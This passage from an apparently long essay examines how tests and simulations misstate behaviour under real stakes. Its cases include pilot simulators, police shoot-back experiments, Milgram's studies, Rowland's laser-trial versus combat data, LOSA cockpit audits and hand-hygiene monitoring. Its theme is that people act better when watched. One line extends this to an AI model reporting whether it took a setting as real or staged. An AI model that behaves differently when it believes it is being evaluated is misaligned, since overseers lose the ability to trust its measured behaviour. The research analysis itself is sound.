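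Fitzgerald also makes a statistical argument that applies to simulators. Two settings can produce the same average behavior even though a safety measure has a different effect in each. Suppose an airline gives a new checklist to half of its pilots and counts how often each group abandons a bad approach. In the simulator, pilots with the checklist abandon 72% of bad approaches and the others abandon 68%. In real flights, the figures are 80% and 60%. The average is 70% in both settings, so the simulator looks accurate, but it understates the benefit of the checklist by 16 percentage points. The airline can find this out only by testing the checklist in both settings, as Merry and colleagues did with their system for giving drugs.

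### A reward for continuing

Money made people more careful in the lottery experiments because the careful option protected their winnings. In live work, there is often a financial incentive to take the riskier option. For example, a crew may feel pressure to land as planned because diverting a flight is expensive.

Causse and colleagues studied this pressure in *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots*. The paper is about plan continuation error, in which a pilot keeps to the flight plan despite bad weather. Volunteers did a simplified landing task using a reproduction of a real aircraft instrument, while the researchers varied the financial incentive and the uncertainty of the instrument's reading. The volunteers made risky decisions more often when money was involved, particularly when uncertainty was high. Their heart rates also rose in the paid condition, and they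 looked at the instrument for longer when it was hard to interpret.

Real stakes lowered caution in this experiment because the experimenters tied the money to a different kind of behavior. The task involved nothing like the danger of a crash, so it can't show how a pilot would weigh an airline's money against the lives on board. Still, the result shows that a simulator session without commercial pressure may overstate how willing crews are to abandon a landing.

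Real money produced both Holt and Laury's average of 7.2 safe choices and the risky landings. A tester who adds a cash bonus to try to make a simulator more realistic could therefore make people either more cautious or more willing to take risks, depending on whether the bonus is for avoiding mistakes or for finishing the task.

### An opponent who shoots back

Experimenters can't expose police officers to real gunfire, but they can use pain as a substitute. In the Netherlands, the psychologists Raôul Oudejans and Arne Nieuwenhuys ran experiments comparing how officers shot with and without an opponent who could hit them. In the first, 17 officers fired at cardboard targets and then at a live opponent who occasionally fired back with cartridges of colored soap, which hurt on impact. According to *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians that covers this work, the officers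 shot less accurately at the opponent. One group then practiced for three hours against opponents who fired back, and the other practiced on cardboard. Afterwards, the first group no longer shot worse under threat, but the second group still did.

In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) repeated the comparison with 27 officers. Both conditions used a human opponent, so the main difference was the threat of being hit. Before training, accuracy again fell under threat. This mostly reflects a loss of skill rather than caution, since officers don't miss a target by choosing to take more risk.

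We can learn more about caution from the officers' speed and movements. *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), a pilot experiment with seven officers, found that they acted faster when the opponent could shoot back. Li and Cui's review of eye-tracking research, *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026), adds that the officers blinked about three times as often and were more likely to turn their backs while reloading. They were protecting themselves, but this meant they saw less of what the opponent was doing.

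Unlike these exercises, *Shoot or don't shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) gave officers a reason to hold fire. Thirty-six officers watched life-size suspects appear suddenly on a screen. Some drew a gun and fired, while others had empty hands and surrendered. In one condition a "shoot-back cannon" was ready to fire plastic bullets at the officers' legs, and in the other it was switched off. Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias*, which summarizes the procedure, reports that each officer completed 48 trials in each condition and was hit by the cannon five to seven times over the session. The researchers varied which condition came first, so practice can't explain the difference between the conditions.

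| | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot | 11.8% | 18.3% |
| Time to shoot an armed suspect | 493 ms | 467 ms |
| Shooting accuracy | 83.7% | 78.1% |

Officers shot more surrendering suspects when they might get hurt. They also responded a little sooner to suspects who had a gun. They looked in nearly the same places, and they fired wrongful shots about a tenth of a second sooner than correct ones, so they were probably firing before they could see whether the suspect had a weapon. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected to see and less on what was in front of them.

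In the diffusion model, an officer like this starts closer to the "shoot" threshold than to the "hold fire" threshold, and so needs less evidence to shoot. With caution *a* = 2 and skill *v* = 1, an officer who starts midway between the thresholds shoots about 12% of surrendering suspects. If the starting point moves toward "shoot" by just under a tenth of the distance between the thresholds, the figure rises to about 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a small shift in readiness can add many wrongful shots even if the officer sees just as well as before.

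Acting sooner in this way may protect the officer, but officers who don't wait for certainty will sometimes shoot a person holding a phone. Reaction times help explain why officers are tempted to act early. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a later paper on training police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects holding a gun toward the ground needed about 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at the suspect needed about 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits for certainty may therefore be hit first.

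Practice under threat restored the officers' aim in the earlier experiments, but a follow-up that Li and Cui describe found no such benefit for their judgment. Wrongful shootings rose from 9.7% under low threat to 16.5% under high threat, and three weeks of training did not change the gap. Some officers may be less affected by threat than others. In another Dutch experiment, members of arrest teams reported almost no extra anxiety under threat and their accuracy stayed at about 81%, while ordinary officers became more anxious. Selection could explain this difference as easily as experience, since police forces choose calm people for these teams.

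Pressure seems to affect aim more than decisions. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure cut shooting accuracy by 14.8% and made wrong decisions only slightly more likely.

Officers may also show restraint in real encounters that the cannon experiment does not bring out. The paper on police cadets cites research on Norwegian officers who tended to hold their fire in real confrontations until the attack had begun. An officer on the street has time to talk or step back, and can end up in court for shooting the wrong person. In the experiment, a surrendering suspect appears on a screen for a moment and cannot be hurt. The cannon made the danger partly real only for the officer, which may have tilted the experiment toward shooting.

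### Emergencies with and without warning

Krois and Haas suggested, but could not show, that nuclear operators reacted faster in the simulator because they expected an emergency. Experiments with airline pilots test that idea better because both the expected and the unexpected emergencies take place in a simulator.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that appear in their periodic training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots faced each emergency both in the familiar form used in training and in less predictable circumstances. They responded appropriately, and much alike, to the familiar versions. When the emergency was unexpected, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

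*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) compared how the same twenty airline pilots recovered from an expected stall and an unexpected one in a moving simulator. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose first, which feels wrong in an aircraft that is already sinking. The pilots had more trouble following the steps of the trained recovery when the stall surprised them.

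The same people, in the same kind of machine and with nothing real at stake, did worse without a warning. That supports the explanation Krois and Haas gave, and it means a scheduled check can overstate how reliably a pilot will carry out a safety procedure. The result is weaker evidence about caution. A pilot who pulls the nose up in a stall has probably misread the situation or forgotten a step under pressure, rather than decided to accept more risk. In diffusion-model terms, surprise seems to affect skill more than the amount of evidence a person demands.

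Both experiments probably understate the effect of surprise in real operations, because even the pilots who faced "unexpected" events had come to a simulator to take part in research.

### Believing that the harm is real

Most of these experiments changed the consequences and told people about the change. People can also believe different things about the consequences when the consequences themselves are the same. The best-known case comes from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever the man made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake.

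The participants were members of the public with no training in the task and no license or career to lose, so the result can't be applied directly to pilots or surgeons. But the experiment bears on whether people take more care when they think the harm is real, because some participants saw through the deception. In a questionnaire afterwards, only a little more than half said they had fully believed that the man was getting painful shocks.

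In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed an unpublished comparison by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were real stopped at lower levels than people who had doubts. People who thought someone was in pain were more likely to refuse to continue.

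We would expect this pattern if believing the harm is real makes people more careful with others. But Milgram did not assign belief at random, and he asked about it only after the session. A man who had gone all the way to the highest shock had a strong reason to say, and perhaps to remember, that he had never thought it was real. His behavior could therefore have shaped his stated belief, rather than the reverse. The same problem arises when an AI model states that it took a setting to be real or staged. Suspicious people may also respond to orders differently from trusting ones. The reanalysis makes a link between belief and caution more plausible, but it can't show how much of the gap belief caused.

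### Flying low in a simulator

Many studies of professionals' risk-taking measure behavior in a simulator without varying anything. Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy (2023), in *Understanding Risk-Taking Propensity*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 100 members of the public and 17 pilots at the University of New South Wales. The pilots then flew a low-level task in a simulator. The researchers recorded each pilot's minimum altitude and took a higher one as a sign of greater caution. Australian rules for this kind of flight set a minimum of 500 feet over unpopulated areas.

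Pilots scored higher than the public on a scale for thrill and adventure seeking. Among the pilots, though, those who scored as more willing to take risks on two of the scales flew higher than the others. Together, those two scales accounted for 64% of the variation in the pilots' risky flying.

One advantage of altitude as a measure of caution is that it is a physical margin and does not depend on a supervisor's opinion. The study also gives airlines a reason not to reject applicants for high scores on adventurousness. But 17 people is a very small group for this analysis. Two unrelated scales, chosen in advance, would account for about 12% of the differences in such a group by chance alone, and more if researchers picked the best two from a longer list.

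Even a larger group would not show whether the pilots would behave the same way in a real aircraft. Perhaps the thrill seekers flew higher because they have learned to restrain themselves, as they would in the air. They may also have found a simulated descent too dull to bother with. To distinguish these explanations, Ebrahim and colleagues would have to measure the same pilots in real low flying, for example from the position records that many light aircraft already carry. Without such data, the altitudes show how cautious the pilots were in a simulator, but not what margins they keep in the air or how they rank there.

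### The size of the real stakes

Participants did not consistently become more or less cautious when experiments changed the stakes, the danger or the warning. The last column of the table gives the worst that could actually happen to someone because of a bad decision.

| Condition | Effect on caution | Worst real consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Large cash prizes in place of imaginary ones | Higher, for the person's own winnings | Winning $9 and not $346.50 |
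| Financial incentive in a landing task | Lower | Missing out on a payment |
| Threat of a painful hit | Lower toward surrendering suspects | A painful hit from a plastic bullet |
| No warning of an emergency | Unclear; pilots followed procedures less well | None |
| Belief that another person is in pain | Probably higher, but nobody assigned belief at random | None for the "victim" |

These stakes are tiny compared with those of live work. Nobody in the lottery experiments could lose money they had brought, and no officer risked anything worse than a bruise. According to Tactical Science, Nieuwenhuys and colleagues acknowledge that the cannon causes only modest anxiety compared with a real armed encounter.

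Ethical as well as practical constraints limit these experiments. *A Reasonable Officer*, a paper on stress in lethal-force training, notes that researchers may not manipulate dangerous police encounters to study them, so much of what they know comes from staged ones. Milgram got around this limit by deceiving participants into believing they were harming someone, but ethics committees today would be unlikely to approve his procedure.

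These trends can't safely be extended to mortal danger. Safe choices rose with every increase in cash prizes, but Holt and Laury's formula fits payoffs from a few dollars to a few hundred, so it doesn't show that people would be far more cautious when lives are at stake. A plastic bullet raised wrongful shootings by half. Real bullets would not necessarily raise them much more, because fear in battle is so much stronger than fear of a plastic bullet that it may have different effects.

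## Field exercises compared with combat records

Researchers can't put soldiers in mortal danger to see how they behave, but they can use the records armies have kept of many wars. Armies also hold exercises in which soldiers fight each other with harmless weapons. In the 1980s David Rowland, an analyst at Britain's Defence Operational Analysis Establishment, compared combat records with such exercises and found that riflemen did far less damage in battle. The gap was larger than the one Krois and Haas reported for response times in nuclear control rooms. It is less clear how much of the gap between battle and exercises is due to caution.

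### How a laser decides who is hit

In older exercises, umpires ruled on who was dead. *Human Factors Evaluation of the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System* (Actkinson, 1980) explains that soldiers seldom accepted the rulings because they depended so much on the umpire's judgment. The first replacements for this method needed so many controllers and radios that exercises were limited to a company, or roughly a hundred soldiers. The US Army then developed the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) for whole battalions, and Britain had similar equipment.

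Xerox Electro-Optical Systems' *Trainer Engineering Report (Final) for MILES* (1980) describes how the system simulates gunfire. When a soldier fires a blank, a low-power laser on the rifle sends a coded "kill" message. A "near-miss" message follows at higher power and with more repetitions, so it registers over a wider area. Solar cells on the opponent's helmet and harness detect the signals. A kill message sets off an alarm and disables the opponent's weapon, while a near-miss message alone gives only a warning. A tank may survive a hit, because the electronics apply a set probability of destruction for each type of weapon.

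The engineers included near misses to teach soldiers to take cover. They also tried to avoid "countertraining", meaning practice that leaves soldiers worse prepared for battle.

### More hits in exercises than in battle

Much of what follows about Rowland's work comes from *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990), a talk by Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who built combat models from historical data. According to Dupuy, Rowland had noticed that defending riflemen in British laser-scored trials almost always stopped an attack, whereas attacks in history had usually succeeded. The discrepancy remained after analysts allowed for weapons doing worse in the field than on a proving ground.

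Rowland therefore collected records of more than 100 small-unit battles from the Boer War and the two World Wars. He estimated how effective the soldiers' weapons had been in those battles and compared this with the trials. He published an unclassified summary, *Assessments of Combat Degradation*, in 1986 and a book, *The Stress of Battle*, in 2006. Dupuy reports that Rowland found effectiveness fell by a further factor of 7 to 10 when troops were under real fire.

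Suppose 100 soldiers attack a ridge held by a platoon of 30. In an exercise, the platoon hits 70 of them and the attack collapses. If the platoon is seven to ten times less effective in battle, it hits only 7 to 10 attackers, and at least 90 can still reach the ridge. Such a large drop in effectiveness would explain why attacks that fail in exercises often succeed in war.

Dupuy is inconsistent, however, about which figure the factor reduces. In the talk, he applies it to results from field trials and adds that effectiveness has already fallen by a comparable amount between the proving ground and the field. Elsewhere he writes that small arms in combat had one-seventh to one-tenth of their "theoretical effectiveness". If proving-ground figures implied that the platoon could hit 700 attackers, this second version would predict 70 to 100 hits in battle. That is at least as many as in the exercise,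 so there would be no gap to explain.

The first version better explains the puzzle Rowland started with. It also agrees with *Anti-Armor Defense Data Study* (Young, Baily and colleagues, 1990), a report for the US Army that describes the British analysts as comparing combat with instrumented field trials.

### Some crews fight and others hardly take part

Rowland and Speight (1999) reviewed historical evidence suggesting that the average factor of 7 to 10 arises because a few soldiers fight well and the rest hardly fight at all, rather than because every soldier does worse. Only a modest share of weapon crews contributed fully in combat. Others contributed occasionally, and some did nothing. The proportions differed between armies but were relatively stable within each. The less effective crews probably contributed somewhat more when attacking than when defending.

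Rowland and Speight also proposed a simple rule for predicting whether an attack succeeds. The attackers choose a sector to break through, and they succeed if the number who arrive there is at least a certain multiple of the defenders still alive and active there.

Suppose the attackers need five people for each active defender, and 12 of the platoon's 30 soldiers hold the sector. In the exercise, all 12 are active, so the attackers need 60 people to arrive, but only 30 do. In battle, 90 arrive. If only four of the 12 defenders are active, 20 attackers would have been enough. When fewer defenders are active, fewer attackers are hit on the approach, and those who arrive meet less resistance.

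An experiment that used illness rather than fear found similarly uneven behavior. Franklin Moses, a US Army psychologist, described it at a 1989 conference where Rowland also presented his small-arms work, and the account appears in the Military Operations Research Society's *Human Behavior and Performance as Essential Ingredients in Realistic Modeling of Combat* (1989). Army medical corpsmen volunteered to catch an infectious disease, and biochemical measurements showed that they were equally ill. Yet in a group of eight, one person would typically work almost as well as usual, while another would stop responding to his surroundings for at least two to four hours.

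If fear divides soldiers in a similar way, a commander can't assume that the best shots in an exercise will be the ones who fight under fire. Researchers would need exercise scores and combat records for the same soldiers to test this, but Rowland compared weapons and units, often from different generations.

### The dispute over S. L. A. Marshall

The idea that most soldiers contribute little is older than Rowland's work. S. L. A. Marshall, the US Army's chief historian in Europe during the Second World War, made a more extreme claim in *Men Against Fire*. He said that interviews with units just out of combat showed that only 15% of infantry soldiers fired their weapons.

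The evidence for this figure is poor. According to Dupuy, American historians later showed that Marshall had lacked both the time and the opportunity to hold the interviews he described. Researchers in New Zealand carefully interviewed their country's soldiers and found that most had fired in combat.

Dupuy deplored Marshall's lack of documentation but defended his conclusion. He had known Marshall and thought him a shrewd reporter, and many infantry officers whose judgment he respected agreed with the claim. He doubted the New Zealand interviews because few men would admit after a war that they had not fired. This objection also applies to Marshall, who claimed to have asked the soldiers.

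Dupuy mainly argued that Rowland had shown Marshall to be essentially right, since one-seventh, or about 14%, is very close to Marshall's 15%. Young and colleagues also describe the British results as confirming Marshall's work. But Marshall's figure is the share of soldiers who fired, while Rowland's factor compares the effectiveness of weapons in exercises and in battle. If all 30 soldiers on the ridge fired in battle but hit one-seventh as many attackers as in the exercise, Rowland would find a factor of 7, even though Marshall's claim that only about 15% fired would be wrong.

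Rowland and Speight's review supports the weaker claim that some crews do not contribute at all. The similarity between 14% and 15% may be a coincidence and should not restore confidence in Marshall's number.

### Cover, suppression and fear

Much of the rifle fire in a battle is meant to suppress the enemy, making them keep their heads down so that they can't shoot or move. *Grayburn* (Thomson and Watling, 2026) recommends that the next British rifle should suppress targets at 400 meters but kill reliably only within 150 meters. A defender who ducks when bullets pass close to him is protecting himself, and he hits nobody while he is down.

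Laser-scored exercises give soldiers much less reason to duck than combat does. A soldier who ignores the near-miss signal and keeps shooting risks nothing worse from the laser than a disabled rifle. In battle, troops often first learn they are under fire from the crack of passing bullets and the thump that follows. Trevor Nash, writing in the defense magazine MT (2022), argues that exercises reproduce so few of these effects that they can teach soldiers the wrong lessons.

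Soldiers also learn the wrong things about cover from the equipment. As Nash points out, lasers can't pass through leaves or grass, so a bush that wouldn't stop a bullet protects a soldier in an exercise. In a 1978 trial of MILES in Colorado, Actkinson found that hiding could also be harder than in battle, because reflections from the sensors gave soldiers away at 1,500 meters or more. The battery pack also pulled helmets backward, so the sensors could miss a shot to the face. A soldier who learns to exploit such faults may look careful or reckless in an exercise for reasons unrelated to his behavior under fire.

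Other faults make shooting easier. A laser beam arrives instantly and doesn't drop over distance, so soldiers don't have to aim ahead of a running opponent or above a distant one. This raises the number of hits in an exercise even if soldiers are just as cautious.

Attackers may take more risks in an exercise too. If they run across open ground because a laser can't hurt them, they are easy targets. In battle, the same soldiers might crawl, wait for smoke or refuse to move. The defenders would then hit fewer people even if they shot as calmly as in the exercise, and part of Rowland's factor would reflect the attackers' caution. We can't tell how much of the factor comes from each side without knowing how long soldiers on both sides were exposed to fire in the trials and in battle.

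Dupuy considered fear in a lethal environment the most important thing missing from exercises. The soldiers in the Colorado trial liked training with MILES and thought it helped them a lot. But Dupuy notes that Rowland did not try to explain why effectiveness fell, so the data do not show that fear was the cause.

The effect of fear on shooting could also depend on the situation. Police officers who faced painful training rounds fired sooner, whereas infantry in battle seem to fire less or hit less. Both may have been protecting themselves, since shooting first may be the best protection against a suspect a few meters away, while a rifleman under fire from a distant ridge is usually safer lying down.

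### Who controls the danger in training

Infantry also train with real ammunition, usually against targets, which restores some of the danger of combat. Because soldiers have died in training, armies impose safety rules on these exercises. In *Risk Mitigation and Leadership in Tactical U.S. Army Infantry Training*, Staeheli (2017) examined whether the rules leave soldiers less prepared for war.

Staeheli, a US Army major, accepts that exercises give up realism to reduce risk. He shows that the danger zones the Army draws around small-arms fire expanded between 1942 and 2012, and argues that safety officials ignored improvements in weapon accuracy. Units end up training for whatever the range staff allow, which may not resemble their wartime mission.

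Staeheli considers the Army's written rules on managing risk sound, but he objects that commanders have handed their authority to Range Control, an office outside the unit's chain of command. Range Control decides how close soldiers may fire to their own side and when they must shift their aim. In combat, infantry officers make these decisions themselves. Officers can apply for exemptions, but he says the process is so inefficient that it forces junior leaders to compromise their integrity.

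The thesis relies on doctrine, psychology and three historical cases, from Korea, Vietnam and Panama, so it can't measure how much the rules reduce preparedness. Its account of who makes the decisions still matters for judging caution. When an outside office sets every safety distance, a unit's clean record on the range mostly reflects that office's caution, and is weak evidence of the margin a young lieutenant would choose on his own with the enemy close and his soldiers asking for supporting fire.

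### Why soldiers might do less damage under fire

A soldier may hit fewer people in battle than in an exercise because he is protecting himself, confused, unable to see a target or unwilling to kill. Only some of these reasons count as caution, and several can operate at once. Suppose half the platoon can see a target, half of those soldiers fire, and their shots hit half as often as in the exercise. The platoon is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 as effective, which is within Rowland's range even though no single change is dramatic. Self-protection may account for only one or two of the three changes.

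Soldiers who keep down are being cautious about their own safety, though this can leave comrades in greater danger. Confusion is a loss of skill. Poor visibility makes the task harder, but a soldier who waits to make sure a vague shape isn't a friend before shooting is being cautious with someone else's life. Reluctance to kill reduces harm to the enemy and may increase it on the soldier's own side, so whether it counts as caution depends on whose safety we consider.

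Evidence suggests that visibility and haste affect shooting accuracy a great deal. In *Small Arms, Small Data*, Salt (2016) gathered 83 figures on shooting from 19 sources, including combat, police shootings and range trials. He converted each figure into the aiming error that would produce the same hit rate on a visible, stationary target.

Salt's trend lines imply a typical error at 50 meters of about 3 meters in combat and 25 centimeters in range trials. At that distance, roughly one shot in 220 would hit a target half a meter square in combat, compared with almost half in the trials. These figures are rough, especially because the range trials varied widely around their trend line, but they show that a soldier can fire constantly and still hit very little.

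Most of the combat figures come from jungle fighting in Vietnam and Malaya. Australian troops in Vietnam fought at an average distance of 23 meters, often without seeing the enemy clearly, and 42% of their ambushes took place in darkness. Trained American snipers with night sights hit their targets with one shot in six at an average of 148 meters. Snipers differ from ordinary infantry in skill and probably in temperament, but seeing the target and having time to aim also help.

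Salt's data indicate that, within about 100 meters, aiming error grows as the target gets closer. He tentatively concludes that this is mostly because stress makes people shoot hastily. However, error also grew at short range in trials and qualification shoots, where nobody was firing back, so fear of the enemy can't be the whole reason. Even when stress does make a soldier shoot hastily, he may be doing so deliberately to spend less time exposed, or he may be losing control of his aim.

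Rowland and Speight's findings offer a limited test of the other explanations. A general reluctance to kill should hold soldiers back in attack as well as defense, so it doesn't easily explain why the less effective crews probably contributed more when attacking. Self-protection fits somewhat better, because a defender can stay at the bottom of a trench while an attacker has to move with the others. The lasting differences between armies also suggest that training, leadership or organization matters, since a fixed human instinct would affect every army similarly. Individual soldiers may still have been reluctant to kill.

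A joint American and British project on anti-tank weapons could have separated the causes more directly. For each battle, Young and colleagues wanted to record how many anti-tank weapons had the enemy in view, how many rounds they fired, and how many tanks they destroyed. These numbers would let an analyst tell apart crews who saw nothing, crews who held their fire, and crews who fired and missed. Reluctance to shoot a visible person might also matter less because the target is a vehicle.

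The team planned to cover 100 actions if a first set proved feasible, and described 14 from the fighting around Mortain, France, in August 1944. They were collecting data for a later analysis, so they did not calculate how far anti-tank crews fell short of their trial performance.

### Problems with using old battles as a baseline

Trials and battles differ in more than danger. Commanders in battle choose when to attack and often wait until they have more troops, artillery support or tired opponents. An exercise may begin with fresh defenders and no bombardment. Attacks would then succeed more often in battles than in exercises, even if the defenders were equally brave and shot equally well in both. Dupuy calls Rowland's methods "impeccable", but does not explain in his summary how Rowland adjusted for these differences.

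The soldiers and rifles in the combat sample also differed from those in the laser trials. The sample runs from the Boer War to 1945, so its rifles were older and its armies varied widely in shooting skill. The historian Spencer Jones describes how effective Boer rifle fire led the British to improve their own training. By 1914, British infantry could inflict disproportionate casualties on the Germans.

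Fatigue may explain another part of the gap. As a rule of thumb, Dupuy's combat model subtracts 5% of a unit's original effectiveness for each day of continuous fighting, so exhaustion would reduce defenders' effectiveness by at most half. An army should still expect fatigue in real war, but its effects are separate from those of caution.

Records of battles are also incomplete and often biased. Dupuy thought that errors in historical data generally amounted to much less than a factor of two. If the records understated the defenders' effectiveness by a full factor of two, Rowland's 7 to 10 would fall to between 3.5 and 5. If exhaustion accounted for another factor of two, it would fall to between 1.75 and 2.5. This case is pessimistic because not every unit was exhausted and random errors should partly cancel out over more than 100 battles. Errors in the same direction would not cancel out,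 however, and the choice of battles could introduce them. Young and colleagues, for example, found Mortain unusually well documented because it was a turning point in the campaign, and such battles may not be typical.

Dupuy concluded that exercise results were useless for checking combat models. That goes too far if the gap between exercises and combat is stable, since an analyst could then divide the hits in an exercise by a known factor. This was the hope behind the anti-tank project, which was meant to combine field tests with historical data. But one factor will not work for every army if the share of active crews varies widely between them.

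Dupuy gives an example of a model that left out such differences. In the early 1960s, analysts at NATO's military headquarters in Europe tested the ATLAS model on the German invasion of Western Europe in 1940. It predicted that the Allies, who had more troops and better tanks, would advance to the Rhine. After the analysts adjusted it, it predicted that they would reach Berlin. In the real campaign, Germany defeated France in six weeks. Dupuy blamed the error on the model's failure to represent German strategy and the relative effectiveness of the two sides. Dividing every army's exercise results by eight would also ignore differences in how well armies fight.

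## How professionals work when they are being checked

The effect of being checked is easier to isolate in airlines and hospitals than in the military, where the danger, the weapons and the enemy all change at once when soldiers go from an exercise into battle. Airline and hospital staff do real work every day, and someone checks them only some of the time. If they behave differently when they are checked, the observer effect is the most likely reason.

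### Why Delta put observers in its cockpits

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether a new course had changed how its pilots flew. The course taught crew resource management, which covers how pilots communicate, share work and correct each other's mistakes. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) explains that Delta could judge this only from simulator sessions that imitated a whole flight and from line checks, in which an examiner rides along on an ordinary flight and grades the crew. Many managers thought these were good at finding pilots who lacked skill but poor at showing how crews worked together on a normal day.

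*Monitoring Safety During Normal ATS Operations* (2003), a paper from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports that examiners find fewer than 1% of line checks unsatisfactory and that pilots display their best behavior during them, which is not necessarily their normal behavior. Darby (2012), in *Drawing the Line*, reports that IranAir staff were blunter, writing that pilots are under high pressure to fake their ability because they can fail.

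Simulator sessions lack the commercial pressure that Causse and colleagues imitated with money. According to ICAO's airline manual *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), pilots on ordinary flights weigh safety against the need to run the flight economically and efficiently, but in training they fly "by the book".

Delta therefore asked researchers at the University of Texas to watch ordinary flights. Within three months, observers had watched more than 450 from the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit. Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) describes similar projects at several other airlines, which found that crews worked together quite differently in the air than in training. In 1996 the researchers and Continental Airlines extended the method to record errors and how crews dealt with them. This became the Line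 Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA.

### What the airline promises its pilots

The researchers' biggest worry was that pilots would see the observer as another examiner. Several of LOSA's rules are meant to prevent this. The airline's management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results for discipline, and every pilot should get a copy. A crew can turn the observer away without giving a reason. Observers don't write down names, dates or flight numbers, and they send their forms to a site that both sides trust, often outside the airline.

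Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline. Management and the association each list candidates, and only people on both lists take part. Observers are supposed to be unobtrusive, but they must know when to speak up about a danger, so their presence gives the crew a little extra protection.

The number of crews that refuse observers is a rough measure of trust. If many refuse, the airline should suspend the audit. Klinect and colleagues, who developed LOSA, say that few crews refuse, and that after more than 2,200 observed flights they know of no airline that disciplined a pilot over anything an observer saw.

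### Errors and deliberate rule-breaking

By 2013 the LOSA Collaborative, which the developers set up to run audits, had records of more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Werfelman's *Intentionally Noncompliant* (2013) reports from a talk by the Collaborative's chief executive, James Klinect, that observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from the rules on 49% of the flights. Common examples were leaving out altitude callouts, running a checklist from memory, and continuing to land when the rules required the crew to break off. Cord and Powell's *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (2024) reports a similar result for the US Air Force's transport arm, with deliberate rule-breaking on 40% of 700 flights observed between 2019 and 2023.

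Breaking a rule can be a cautious choice, as it can be when pilots disobey collision-avoidance orders. In one case Klinect described, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on the approach. The captain told his first officer to ignore the instruction so the aircraft would reach a steady landing speed by 1,500 feet. He was protecting one safety margin, but controllers rely on assigned speeds to keep aircraft apart, and he never told them he was slowing down.

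Landings give a better measure of caution. An approach is unstable if, close to the ground, the aircraft is too fast, too slow, sinking too quickly or off the correct path. The standard advice is to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. About 4% of the flights had an unstable approach, and the crews went around in only 3% of those. They landed without trouble in 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centerline in 10%.

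Counts of all errors vary much more, partly because observers differ in what they count as an error. Observers recorded at least one error on 64% of 1,310 flights by US airlines, according to Flight Safety Foundation, and on 94% of flights in IranAir's first audit, according to Darby. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) used an even stricter standard. Berman rode on 60 ordinary flights, tried to record every departure from procedure, however small, and counted 899, or 15 per flight. But one airline's checklists alone had 197 items, and pilots could depart from each in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews departed from procedure in well under 1% of the opportunities.

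The pilots caught and then corrected or discussed only 18% of these deviations. Dismukes and Berman compare this with 36% of errors caught in an early set of LOSA results, and 63% detected and managed in a simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli. Dismukes and Berman suspect that simulations don't fully reproduce the pressures of real flights, which would make crews look better at catching errors than they are. But Berman recorded trivial slips that other observers would have ignored, and crews have little reason to correct those. We therefore can't tell from the three figures how much of the difference comes from the simulator.

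The figure for deliberate rule-breaking has a similar weakness. Observers can't know what a pilot intended, so they infer it from what the crew says and does. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times during one phase of flight, the observer counts it as one deliberate violation, though the pilots may just have been tired. *State of the Art LOSA* (Joseph and Moulin, 2005), a review for the French civil aviation authority, argues that nobody can reliably classify an error without asking the pilot about it. It also notes that most of the documents on LOSA came from LOSA's developers.

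### Hand cleaning in and out of sight

LOSA has no data on the same crews flying without an observer. Hospitals can compare observed and unobserved hand cleaning, because electronic dispensers keep counting each use after the observers leave. Hand cleaning is a simple precaution that staff take to protect patients from infection.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) used such a system for eight months in two units of a Canadian hospital. ("Hawthorne effect" is another name for the observer effect.) The system logged every use of soap or alcohol rub and tracked where the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors were. According to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014), the auditors came unannounced but wore white coats, and neither they nor the staff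 knew the study's purpose.

Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of sight at the same time (*p* = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). In the previous week, staff had used the dispensers later in the auditor's sight 1.07 times an hour (*p* < 0.001).

An auditor might happen to arrive when a hallway is busy, which would raise the count without any change in behavior. Srigley and colleagues therefore checked the rate one to five minutes before each arrival. It was 1.50, so the increase came after the auditor appeared (*p* = 0.009). Hand cleaning did not change significantly inside patients' rooms, where the auditor could not see the staff.

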